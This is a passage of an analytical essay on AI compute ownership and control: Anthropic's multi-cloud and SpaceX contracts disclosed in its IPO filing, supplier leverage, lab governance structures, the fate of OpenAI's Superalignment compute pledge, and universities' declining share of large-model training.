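The strongest argument for leaving ownership to companies is that AI chips are a risky investment. They lose value quickly, and nobody knows how much customers will pay for AI in five years. If the hyperscalers have built too much, their shareholders lose first, and taxpayers are not left owning obsolete chips. Nvidia warns its shareholders that it may be unable to reduce its commitments if demand falls. If OpenAI defaults on its leases in Ohio, Nvidia might have to take them over or look for another tenant, and it might not recover its losses from OpenAI.

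The public also bears some of the cost. Many American states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax, which reduces their revenue whether or not the project succeeds. Federal rules also reduce the tax that companies owe. Nvidia's tax rate was 16.5% in the quarter to July 2026, against a statutory 21%, a difference of about $3.2 billion on that quarter's profit. The research tax credit accounts for part of the gap. Other companies can claim the same reliefs, so not all of that sum can fairly be counted as a subsidy for AI.

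Households can lose money on a failed data centre more directly through the electricity grid, even though they own none of its chips. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and Akimitsu cites projections of 6.7–12% by 2028. A typical new power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, compared with under two in 2008, and a new transmission line can take four to eight years to build. Utilities generally recover the cost of such lines through electricity bills. If a data centre closes early or never opens, other customers may have to pay for the equipment the utility built for it, unless the contract makes the data centre's owner pay.

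## What power does an owner have over a developer that rents?

A developer that rents chips can use them only while its contracts last. Companies usually keep the terms secret, but Anthropic had to describe many of its own in October 2026, when it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to sell shares to the public. It amended the filing on 2 November, adding its third-quarter accounts and raising some of the commitments.

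The owner of rented chips can charge more, deliver late, serve its own models first or take the chips back. Whether it would gain from any of these depends on the contract and on how much it needs the tenant.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute and develop competing models. Their contracts require Anthropic to pay a minimum even if it doesn't use the capacity. SpaceX, another competitor, rents to Anthropic on much looser terms. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the amended minimums, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the exit terms.

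| Supplier | Amount | Period | Ways to end the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | The same, for a breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | The same, for a breach by Microsoft; Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
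| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

The first three amounts are minimums and the fourth is a maximum. If Anthropic bought only $100 billion of services from Google by July 2033, it would still owe about $21.3 billion, though the contract allows some adjustments. Anthropic could stop paying SpaceX in the spring of 2027.

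The three minimums total $276.2 billion. Spread evenly over each contract, they come to about $34 billion a year, or half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic can't move this spending to a cheaper supplier, so the minimums tie it to these three companies well into the 2030s. In return, it has a claim on capacity that other developers are also trying to rent.

The value of that claim depends on delivery. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. If Microsoft is late with Anthropic's share, Anthropic can cancel the missing part and save money, but it still won't have the chips. The cloud contracts are not among the 33 documents that Rijo lists as attachments to the October filing, so outsiders cannot check what else a supplier owes for late delivery, or when it may suspend service.

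News reports have given very different totals for Anthropic's commitments, mostly because they count different things:

- **$269.4 billion** covers the three cloud minimums in the October filing, as added up by Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. The amendment raised Google's part by $6.8 billion.
- **$389.9 billion** adds the SpaceX maximum. With the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda the total reaches $475 billion, and with leased chips as much as $750 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.
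- **$517 billion** is a press tally of 11 months of deals, from before the filing, in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.
- **$542–567 billion** combines $417 billion of agreements with various providers and $125–150 billion for additional TPU capacity from 2028 to 2031, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.
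- **$895.4 billion** is Anthropic's own total in the amended filing for purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports it.

The company's own total is the best of these, but Anthropic may never have to pay all of it. According to *Anthropic, Amended*, an analyst newsletter by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), about $213.8 billion depends on conditions or on contracts that one side can end. For example, Anthropic will not owe $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building.

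For now, Anthropic should have no trouble paying. It expects to pay $69.8 billion in the year after 30 September, and it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on that date. The share sale then brought in about $117.6 billion before fees, according to Anthropic (2026).

The later years are less certain. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage, and Kahn notes that many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. If enough of them did, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the same minimums and would have to ask them for easier terms. The suppliers could demand a great deal in exchange.

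### The capacity that SpaceX can take back

In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Elon Musk's AI company had built to train Grok. Grok had too few users to fill the site. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth, but usage and revenue grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. Anthropic used the new capacity to raise paying customers' usage limits.

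Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported a price of $1.25 billion a month for three years, with either side able to leave on 90 days' notice. Musk then described the deal as a 180-day lease. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need it back at some point", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. The two accounts are compatible because SpaceX's June prospectus did not allow notice to be given in the first three months, and three months plus 90 days' notice makes about 180 days.

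The deal has since grown. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the June terms with those in Anthropic's October filing. The monthly payment rises to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, so the earliest end dates are early April and late May. If either side gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would pay at most about $19 billion from December onwards, compared with the $120.5 billion in the headlines.

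Musk also claimed on X in May that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. The press release had no such condition, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, could not establish whether the contract did. Hajdari, in *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'*, points out that Musk gave no threshold for harm, so he might be the only judge of it.

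From early 2027, SpaceX can end the agreements with 90 days' notice for any reason, such as wanting the chips for Grok or Musk disliking what Anthropic is doing with them. A separate right to reclaim the chips for harm would therefore add to SpaceX's power only if SpaceX could use it sooner or with less notice. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed in May, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years and thought the main risk was that Musk would change his mind.

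### How exposed is Anthropic?

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. About half of that, $5.0 billion, went on compute under short-term commitments, which Anthropic makes when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. Its suppliers could soon decline to renew those contracts.

The share of its chips was probably smaller. Anthropic told investors that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. It did not say how much more. If short-term compute costs *r* times as much per unit, its share of capacity is:

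**(5.0 ÷ r) ÷ (5.0 ÷ r + 4.9)**

At the same price (r = 1), the short-term share of capacity is about half. It falls to about 41% at one and a half times the price, 34% at twice the price, and about a quarter at three times the price. This treats all the spending as payment for chips. If some of the other $4.9 billion paid for different infrastructure, the short-term share would be higher.

Anthropic doesn't name the supplier of this compute. SpaceX reported that 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or $5.03 billion, came from a "Customer B". Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*). The two amounts are close enough to suggest that SpaceX supplied most of the short-term compute. But neither company's filing links them, Anthropic may have had other short-term suppliers, and two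 companies can record the same deal differently.

Anthropic's exposure to SpaceX is growing. At $3.1 billion a month, it will pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as it spent on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026. Over a year, these payments will exceed the average annual minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined.

So far, the owners' power over Anthropic shows most clearly in the price they charge. In a shortage, an owner can take a large part of a developer's earnings without threatening to switch anything off. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the drop mainly on the short-term compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. If the short-term compute had cost 20% less, Anthropic would have saved $1 billion and made a profit.

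Anthropic says it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available, but some of the new capacity may come too late. Nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments falls due after September 2027, months after SpaceX could have taken its chips back. Several of the suppliers must first raise money. According to the amended filing, if they cannot, the capacity might be late, smaller or more expensive, or might not come at all. The minimum-spend contracts do not carry the same financing conditions, so Google, Amazon and Microsoft would be the most likely to fill a gap, and they could largely set the price.

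### Shares, loans and a view of a rival's plans

Anthropic's suppliers are also among its largest investors. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Micron and TSMC together bought another $26.0 billion of its shares. Amazon did not take part in that purchase. On 30 September it had valued its Anthropic shares and convertible notes at $238.7 billion, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

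These investments give the suppliers little formal say. Their Class N shares have no votes except where the law requires them, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the founders and an independent trust hold the power to elect directors. Class N shares generally turn into voting shares if a supplier sells them to an unrelated buyer. The financing agreements also cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. Zinner notes that each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps are a weak protection for Anthropic, weaker than the suppliers' lack of votes.

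The suppliers' loans and promises of future investment come with more conditions:

- **Google** has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030 if Anthropic meets revenue targets and conditions in certain compute agreements. Google can delay the money that depends on revenue. The total also shrinks by up to $10 billion if Google used its option to buy shares alongside the public offering.
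- **Amazon** has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements.
- **Broadcom** charges 13% interest instead of 9% on the notes it accepts as chip rent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

Amazon's and Broadcom's terms encourage Anthropic to take more of each lender's capacity or equipment. Anthropic blacked out Google's revenue targets and Amazon's capacity milestones in the published contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding these requirements are. Amazon can also recover some older loans by paying Anthropic less under other agreements, instead of waiting for cash.

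An owner that offers money with conditions has the most influence over a developer that can't raise money elsewhere. Google's and Amazon's remaining offers come to at most $35 billion, less than a third of what Anthropic raised in November. A smaller developer without access to the stock market would find the same conditions much harder to refuse.

A supplier can also learn about a rival by serving it. In its filing, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own compute needs first and might "gain insight" into its business that helps them compete. For example, a supplier that sees a sudden increase in the number of chips Anthropic uses could infer that a large training run has begun. All three companies also sell Claude to their own cloud customers. According to Rijo, Anthropic pays cloud fees on nearly half of its sales.

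Such warnings are weak evidence of what suppliers do. Companies list risks in a share-sale filing partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic doesn't accuse any supplier of favouring itself or misusing information. But SpaceX told its investors in May that it could use its compute for its own AI products, including Grok 5, while renting "select compute capacity" to others (quoted in Willison, 2026). An owner that trains models has an obvious reason to serve itself first when chips are scarce.

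The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) raised similar concerns before Anthropic published its terms. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, using information the agency had legally required all five companies to provide. It found that the cloud companies had received shares or rights to revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted, to exercise some control or to be the exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services.

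The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers. The deals could also make it costly for a developer to change suppliers, and give the cloud company technical and business information that its competitors lacked. The report did not conclude that any company had broken the law.

Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers have since grown larger than their investments in it. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in March 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more, but even the full $30 billion would cover only a quarter of the minimum Anthropic must pay under its Google contract. Most of the money for that contract will have to come from customers and other investors. The concerns about switching costs and information also apply to the newer contracts.

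### How Microsoft's hold on OpenAI loosened

Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The arrangement began when Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and the companies kept it when Microsoft invested again in 2023. If Microsoft did not build enough data centres, OpenAI could not simply rent from a competitor.

The exclusivity ended in stages:

1. In June 2024 the companies announced that OpenAI would also use Oracle's data centres, as an extension of Microsoft's cloud.
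2. In January 2025 Microsoft replaced exclusivity over new capacity with a right of first refusal. OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft chose not to supply what it wanted.
3. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right as well. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, and Microsoft took a stake of about 27% in the restructured company.
4. The following month OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon.

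OpenAI's growth probably did more than any regulator to loosen its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft. To keep that arrangement, Microsoft would have had to finance data centres for all of OpenAI's needs or hold back a company in which it had invested billions. Instead, it let OpenAI rent elsewhere in exchange for a very large purchase commitment. Exclusive control over a developer becomes expensive when the developer needs more chips than one owner wants to buy.

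Microsoft remained important to OpenAI's finances. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, examined accounts in which OpenAI had $34 billion of costs and found that close to half went to Microsoft. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's credit for its plan to have its own chips made, which could reduce its dependence on suppliers. Broadcom would finance production only if Microsoft agreed to buy about 40% of the chips, according to The Information.

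A July 2026 presentation put OpenAI's spending on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 at about $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute* (Stan, 2026). Partners finance a large part of the construction. OpenAI can now make suppliers compete with one another, but it must also keep more of them willing to lend.

### When the owner needs the tenant

Nearly all of Anthropic's compute suppliers have models of their own or lend it money, which could give them power over it, but some depend on Anthropic more than it depends on them. *Adding it Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, divides the yearly value of each supplier's contract with Anthropic by the supplier's revenue. The result is 1.5% for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Google's parent, Alphabet, 39% for Broadcom and 63% for SpaceX. It is about 2,300% for Nscale, because the company has promised to build far more than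 it has ever sold.

Losing Anthropic would reduce a hyperscaler's revenue only slightly, but it might destroy Nscale's business. Amazon, however, has more than revenue at stake. Its holding in Anthropic is worth more than twice the $110 billion minimum, so if Amazon withheld chips from Anthropic to help its own models, it could lose far more on the shares than it gained.

SpaceX has no such holding, as far as the filings show, but if it took back all of Anthropic's capacity and found no other use for it for three months, it would lose $9.3 billion, nearly two-thirds of its third-quarter revenue. SpaceX told the SEC in June that it could easily rent the chips to other customers, because frontier compute was scarce, or use them itself. It had a reason to stress this, because it was arguing that its business did not depend substantially on Anthropic and so it did not have to publish the contracts.

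If SpaceX is right about the shortage, the 90-day clause favours the owner, because SpaceX could find another tenant quickly and Anthropic would struggle to find other chips. In a glut, Anthropic could use the same clause to demand a lower price or leave. The rise in chip rents during 2026 suggests that owners had the advantage for most of the year. But in October Musk wrote that lenders had almost stopped financing companies that depended on AI data centres for their revenue. Tighter credit could ruin some neoclouds while making existing chips even scarcer.

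Anthropic also reduces each supplier's power by using several. It runs its models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and manages the chips as what it calls "a single, fungible pool". Software that it spent years developing assigns work to them. If one supplier raised its price or withdrew capacity, Anthropic could move some of the work to other chips, while a developer whose software ran only on TPUs would have far fewer alternatives.

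Moving work from Google's chips to Amazon's doesn't reduce the minimum that Anthropic owes Google. Software that can run on either company's chips also doesn't help if every supplier is full. Anthropic could probably replace one small supplier within weeks, but SpaceX's share is now so large that any single replacement would need a lot of spare capacity.

Anthropic's other answer is a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases the chips itself while partners find the land and power and run the data centres. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. The arrangement lets Anthropic secure a building and electricity early and commit to particular chips later, when it knows better what it needs. Anthropic also avoids renting from companies that sell rival models, and expects to spend less in the long run.

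Anthropic would still depend on other companies for these sites. It has to pay Broadcom for leased chips, and its partners have to raise money for the buildings before chips can go in. Broadcom and the partners' lenders would gain some of the influence that the cloud companies lost, but neither has a chatbot that competes with Anthropic's.

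## Who decides what a company trains?

Suppliers can limit how much compute a developer gets, but the developer decides how to use it. Researchers propose models and experiments, executives divide the chips among them, and a board of directors can replace the executives. In most companies the shareholders elect the board, but at five leading American developers, a few founders or a nonprofit body can outvote the other shareholders or choose directors without them.

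### Votes and boards

| Company | Who has the deciding power | When other shareholders can win a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects most directors, and seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general votes | If the founders cannot agree among themselves |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | Not in choosing directors |
| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes | If the two disagree |
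| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes | Only if he agrees |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk held about 79% of the votes before the merger with xAI | Only if he agrees |

The Alphabet and Meta figures date from 2025. The SpaceX figure comes from older filings with the US communications regulator, and Musk's share has probably changed since SpaceX absorbed xAI and sold shares to the public. By law, each class of shares votes separately on a few matters, such as changes to that class's rights.

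Shareholders vote on directors, mergers and changes to the company's charter, not on particular models. Even if Zuckerberg lost his voting majority, Meta's other shareholders could not order the company to cancel a training run; they would have to elect directors who would cancel it.

Anthropic has the most complex arrangement. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class A shares for public investors, which carry one vote each, and two special shares that limit the power of those votes. The founders' company owns the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general votes no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, owns the single Class T share and uses it to elect a majority of the directors. The founders' votes normally decide the other seats.

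The founders' voting power is far larger than their financial stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. The seven founders therefore own roughly a tenth of the company together. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not reduce their 50.1% voting power. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears if the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 days.

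Shares with unequal voting rights are common in the industry. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. A trust that elects most of the board is much less common.

Anthropic's trust has little direct say over training. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that under the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. If they objected to a planned model, they could advise against it, or replace directors, who could then replace executives. Replacing people this way could take longer than the training run. The four current trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a physicist and the head of a national security think tank. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust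 a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also finds that the founders can overrule it if they have the support of Anthropic's employees, who have their own class of votes on certain matters.

Outsiders can also use the courts. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects against shareholders' profits. Delaware law lets shareholders sue if they think the directors have failed to do this, and in a listed company, owning $2 million of shares is enough to qualify. But the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it, so a suit over an ordinary training run would probably fail.

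OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation. After its October 2025 restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation owned about 26% of it, slightly less than Microsoft, but kept the right to appoint and remove the directors. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the Foundation's safety committee could halt the release of a model. The attorneys general represent the public, so outsiders have more influence at OpenAI than a minority shareholder has at Meta. But by the time a model is ready for release, OpenAI has already used the compute to train it.

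OpenAI's earlier board had clear legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not keep him out. After it dismissed him in November 2023, more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs and also supplied OpenAI's chips. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had no way to retain the staff who knew how to train the models, and Microsoft had plenty of compute for them to use.

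A laboratory inside a larger company has even less formal protection. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's managers had negotiated for years for more autonomy from Google, and that Google had called off the talks. DeepMind's managers could argue for chips and independence, but Google made the final decision on both.

### How the companies divide their chips

Research managers make most of the choices between experiments, within a budget that executives set, and boards are rarely involved. Experiments used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so small allocations mattered more that year than the decision to start any final training run. According to Epoch AI, the share of OpenAI's compute used for research and training fell to roughly half in 2025, with the rest going to inference for customers. But OpenAI's total compute more than quadrupled that year, so its researchers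 also had far more to work with.

Anthropic's more recent filing shows that the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. That is more than $4.5 billion for research and development and less than $3 billion for serving customers. Some of the money may have gone to other uses.

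Press figures for Anthropic can look inconsistent with this, mainly because they measure other things:

- Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, calculates that Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from $2.51 in early 2025. That covers research as well as customers. Serving customers alone took at most about 18 cents per dollar in the first half of the year.
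- Epoch AI uses reports by The Information to put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60 to 40. The inference figure assumes that the whole cost of serving customers was compute, so it is probably too high.

Anthropic spent more on research compute in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025, while its revenue grew even faster. Its compute spending per dollar of revenue then stopped improving. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, according to Rijo, and Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, or about 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Expensive short-term capacity accounts for much of the increase.

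Google has to divide its chips among more businesses. Its cloud division takes about half of the machine-learning compute and uses some of it to run Gemini for business customers. The other half serves DeepMind and systems such as the ones that recommend content. DeepMind's total therefore depends on how much of the cloud half runs Gemini and how much of the internal half goes to work other than DeepMind's, and both amounts are unknown. Epoch AI guesses that the second is larger, which would leave DeepMind with slightly less than half of Google's compute. Its median estimate is about 40% of the 4 million H100-equivalents that Google probably had running at the end of 2025.

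In mid-2025, Meta split its compute roughly evenly between frontier AI and its recommendation systems. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then changed his priorities. Later that year he offered top researchers very high pay and promised their new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". Meta also signed large contracts to rent chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The laboratory's share has probably risen since, though Meta has not published it. At the end of 2025, the laboratory's estimated compute still equalled only 43% of what Meta owned.

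SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1, where it had trained Grok, to a competitor instead of finding more work for the site itself, and expanded Colossus 2 for its own models. It later reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh (2026) attributes to its AI business in *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit*. SpaceX still trained models and kept most of its chips for itself, but it had decided that renting these particular chips to a competitor was worth more than using them for another Grok experiment.

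### What an hour of training costs

A company that trains a model pays for the chips and also gives up the revenue those chips could have earned elsewhere. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of that forgone revenue. It had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and used less than $3 billion of compute to serve customers, so each dollar of that compute brought in at least $5.46. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, each chip-hour spent serving customers brought in about $11.

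The illustrative training run from the first section needs 35 million chip-hours and costs $70 million in rent. If customers are waiting and would pay the average price, the same hours would earn about $380 million. The company pays the rent in both cases, so the new model has to make up for the lost $380 million. Its future customers will also need chips, which take about 18% of the revenue they bring in. The extra revenue needed to break even is:

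**lost sales ÷ (1 − share of revenue spent on serving) = $380 million ÷ 0.82 ≈ $465 million**

That result depends heavily on how scarce the chips are. The $11 is an average, and the next customer may pay less or need no extra capacity. If no customers are waiting, training displaces no sales. The company might then rent the chips to someone else, but at the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour, it would give up only about $82 million in rent by using them for training.

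SpaceX had a better offer from Anthropic, whose initial payment of $1.25 billion a month works out to about $6 per hour for each of the 280,000 H100-equivalents in Colossus 1. The true price was lower, because the deal also included part of Colossus 2. At $6, the illustrative run would have cost SpaceX about $210 million in lost rent. SpaceX had too few Grok users to fill the site, so it was mostly choosing between renting it out and using it for more research.

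The example leaves out what happens to a developer that stops training. Its rivals release better models, and the $11 starts to fall. Executives can't see that loss in advance, but they can immediately see how many customers have reached their usage limits. This favors customers when a manager has to decide quickly. It also makes it easy to take chips from long-term research, including work that may never lead to a product.

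### OpenAI's 20% for safety

In July 2023, OpenAI tried to protect one kind of research from this pressure. It created a "Superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways for people to control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to this problem over four years.

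The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team and spread its members across other groups. That month, Fortune reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for GPUs and that its total never came close to 20%. Fortune's sources were about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team.

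Fortune's account is credible, since several people gave it and Leike complained publicly about the same problem. But it cannot prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was so loosely worded. It allowed OpenAI to provide 5% of the compute in each of four years, or almost nothing until the final year. OpenAI also didn't say how much compute it had secured, or which research would count.

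The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because "secured to date" tied it to OpenAI's compute in mid-2023, before that compute grew much larger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is about 21,000, or 1.2% of what OpenAI used two years later. If "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, the pledge was larger. But even with a base five times as big, it would have been only about 6% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025.

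No leading developer appears to have made a checkable commitment of this kind since. In May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised "sufficient resources" to carry out their safety policies but did not specify an amount or share of compute.

To be checkable, a promise would need to specify a share of current compute, measured every quarter, and give an outside auditor access to records of which team used which chips. Cloud companies already keep similar records to bill customers. Defining safety research is harder. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a developer could meet a generous target by relabelling work it would have done anyway. A narrower definition would prevent that but might exclude useful safety work done by product teams.

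### Ownership, revenue or leaders' views?

Voting control explains little about the kind of model a company trains. A trust elects most of Anthropic's board, a foundation appoints OpenAI's, and one man controls Meta, yet all three spend heavily on large general-purpose language models. Chip ownership also explains little, since Meta owns millions of chips and the other two rent nearly all of theirs. Ownership does affect how much computing power a laboratory gets, because the laboratories at Google and Meta have to compete with other profitable uses of their companies' chips.

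Revenue explains more. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. He puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Customers paid for much of Anthropic's recent increase. Mowshowitz notes that its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. SpaceX, by contrast, rented out Colossus 1 when Grok didn't attract enough users.

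But present revenue can't explain why Anthropic gave most of its compute to research in a half-year when it was short of capacity for paying customers. Its leaders were betting on future models. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI speed up AI research, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. In the amended filing, Rijo reports, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, which would bring extra safety rules into effect. Anthropic writes that policy itself, and on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic would slow its frontier development only if the rest of the industry did too.

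In a case like this, it is hard to tell whether a leader is acting on conviction or on a revenue forecast, because people who believe that advanced AI will transform the world usually also believe that the best model will earn the most. The two motives are easier to separate at Meta, where the advertising business was already making profitable use of the company's chips. Zuckerberg moved resources towards frontier AI before it had earned much, and no other shareholder could have stopped him. A chief executive who had to win over a sceptical board might have moved more slowly.

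The most plausible account is that expected revenue sets the size of the research budget and pushes companies towards similar models, while leaders' views determine how much they will spend before the revenue arrives. Voting control matters most when a leader wants to do something that investors dislike. Five companies are too few to test this properly, and all of them keep their internal allocations mostly secret.

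The Superalignment team is a useful case because it had support at the top of OpenAI but no customers to bring in revenue. Sutskever, one of its leaders, was both chief scientist and a director when OpenAI promised the team chips. Nobody outside the company had the right to demand those chips on the team's behalf.

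## Who is shut out of training large models, and what follows?

Unlike OpenAI's safety researchers, who worked for a company with plenty of chips, researchers at universities, nonprofits and small firms have to buy, rent or apply for chips. Almost none can pay for a large training run. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses Epoch AI's data, companies alone made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Universities alone made one, and companies and universities made five together. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 between them.

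### How universities lost ground

In the early 2010s, university laboratories made about 65% of the models that used the most compute for their time. By the early 2020s, their share was around 10%. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) bases these figures on about 650 notable models, counting only the top quarter by training compute in each period. It excludes models that were notable only for having many users, because universities usually can't put models in front of customers as companies can. Of the 23 models with more than a billion weights released in 2022, universities made only one without a partner.

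An earlier study, *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), tried to find the cause. In 2012 a neural network trained on GPUs won the ImageNet image-recognition contest, and the study treated the unexpected success of this method, known as deep learning, as a natural experiment. It classified the researchers who wrote 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, ten of them in AI. It used the other 47 conferences to build a "synthetic" comparison, fitted to match the AI conferences' record before 2012. The gap between the two after 2012 is the estimated effect of deep learning.

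| Group of authors | Change in papers per AI conference per year | Average papers per conference per year, all fields |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44 | 23 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 | 67 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −8 | 20 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 | 22 |

The paper's introduction reports 14 fewer papers for universities ranked 201–300, but its detailed results report 8 fewer. Universities ranked 51–200 had no clear change in output. The firms gained mostly by writing with academics. All companies together published about 41 more joint papers per conference each year, and only 8 more on their own. Their partners were mostly at elite universities, so the divide also separated rich universities from poorer ones.

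The method measures how deep learning changed the field, and chips were only part of that change. The large firms also had private datasets, and they hired at least 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Ahmed and Wahed blame compute partly because the firms published more on deep learning topics than universities did, but better data or staff could have produced the same pattern.

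### What a university can run

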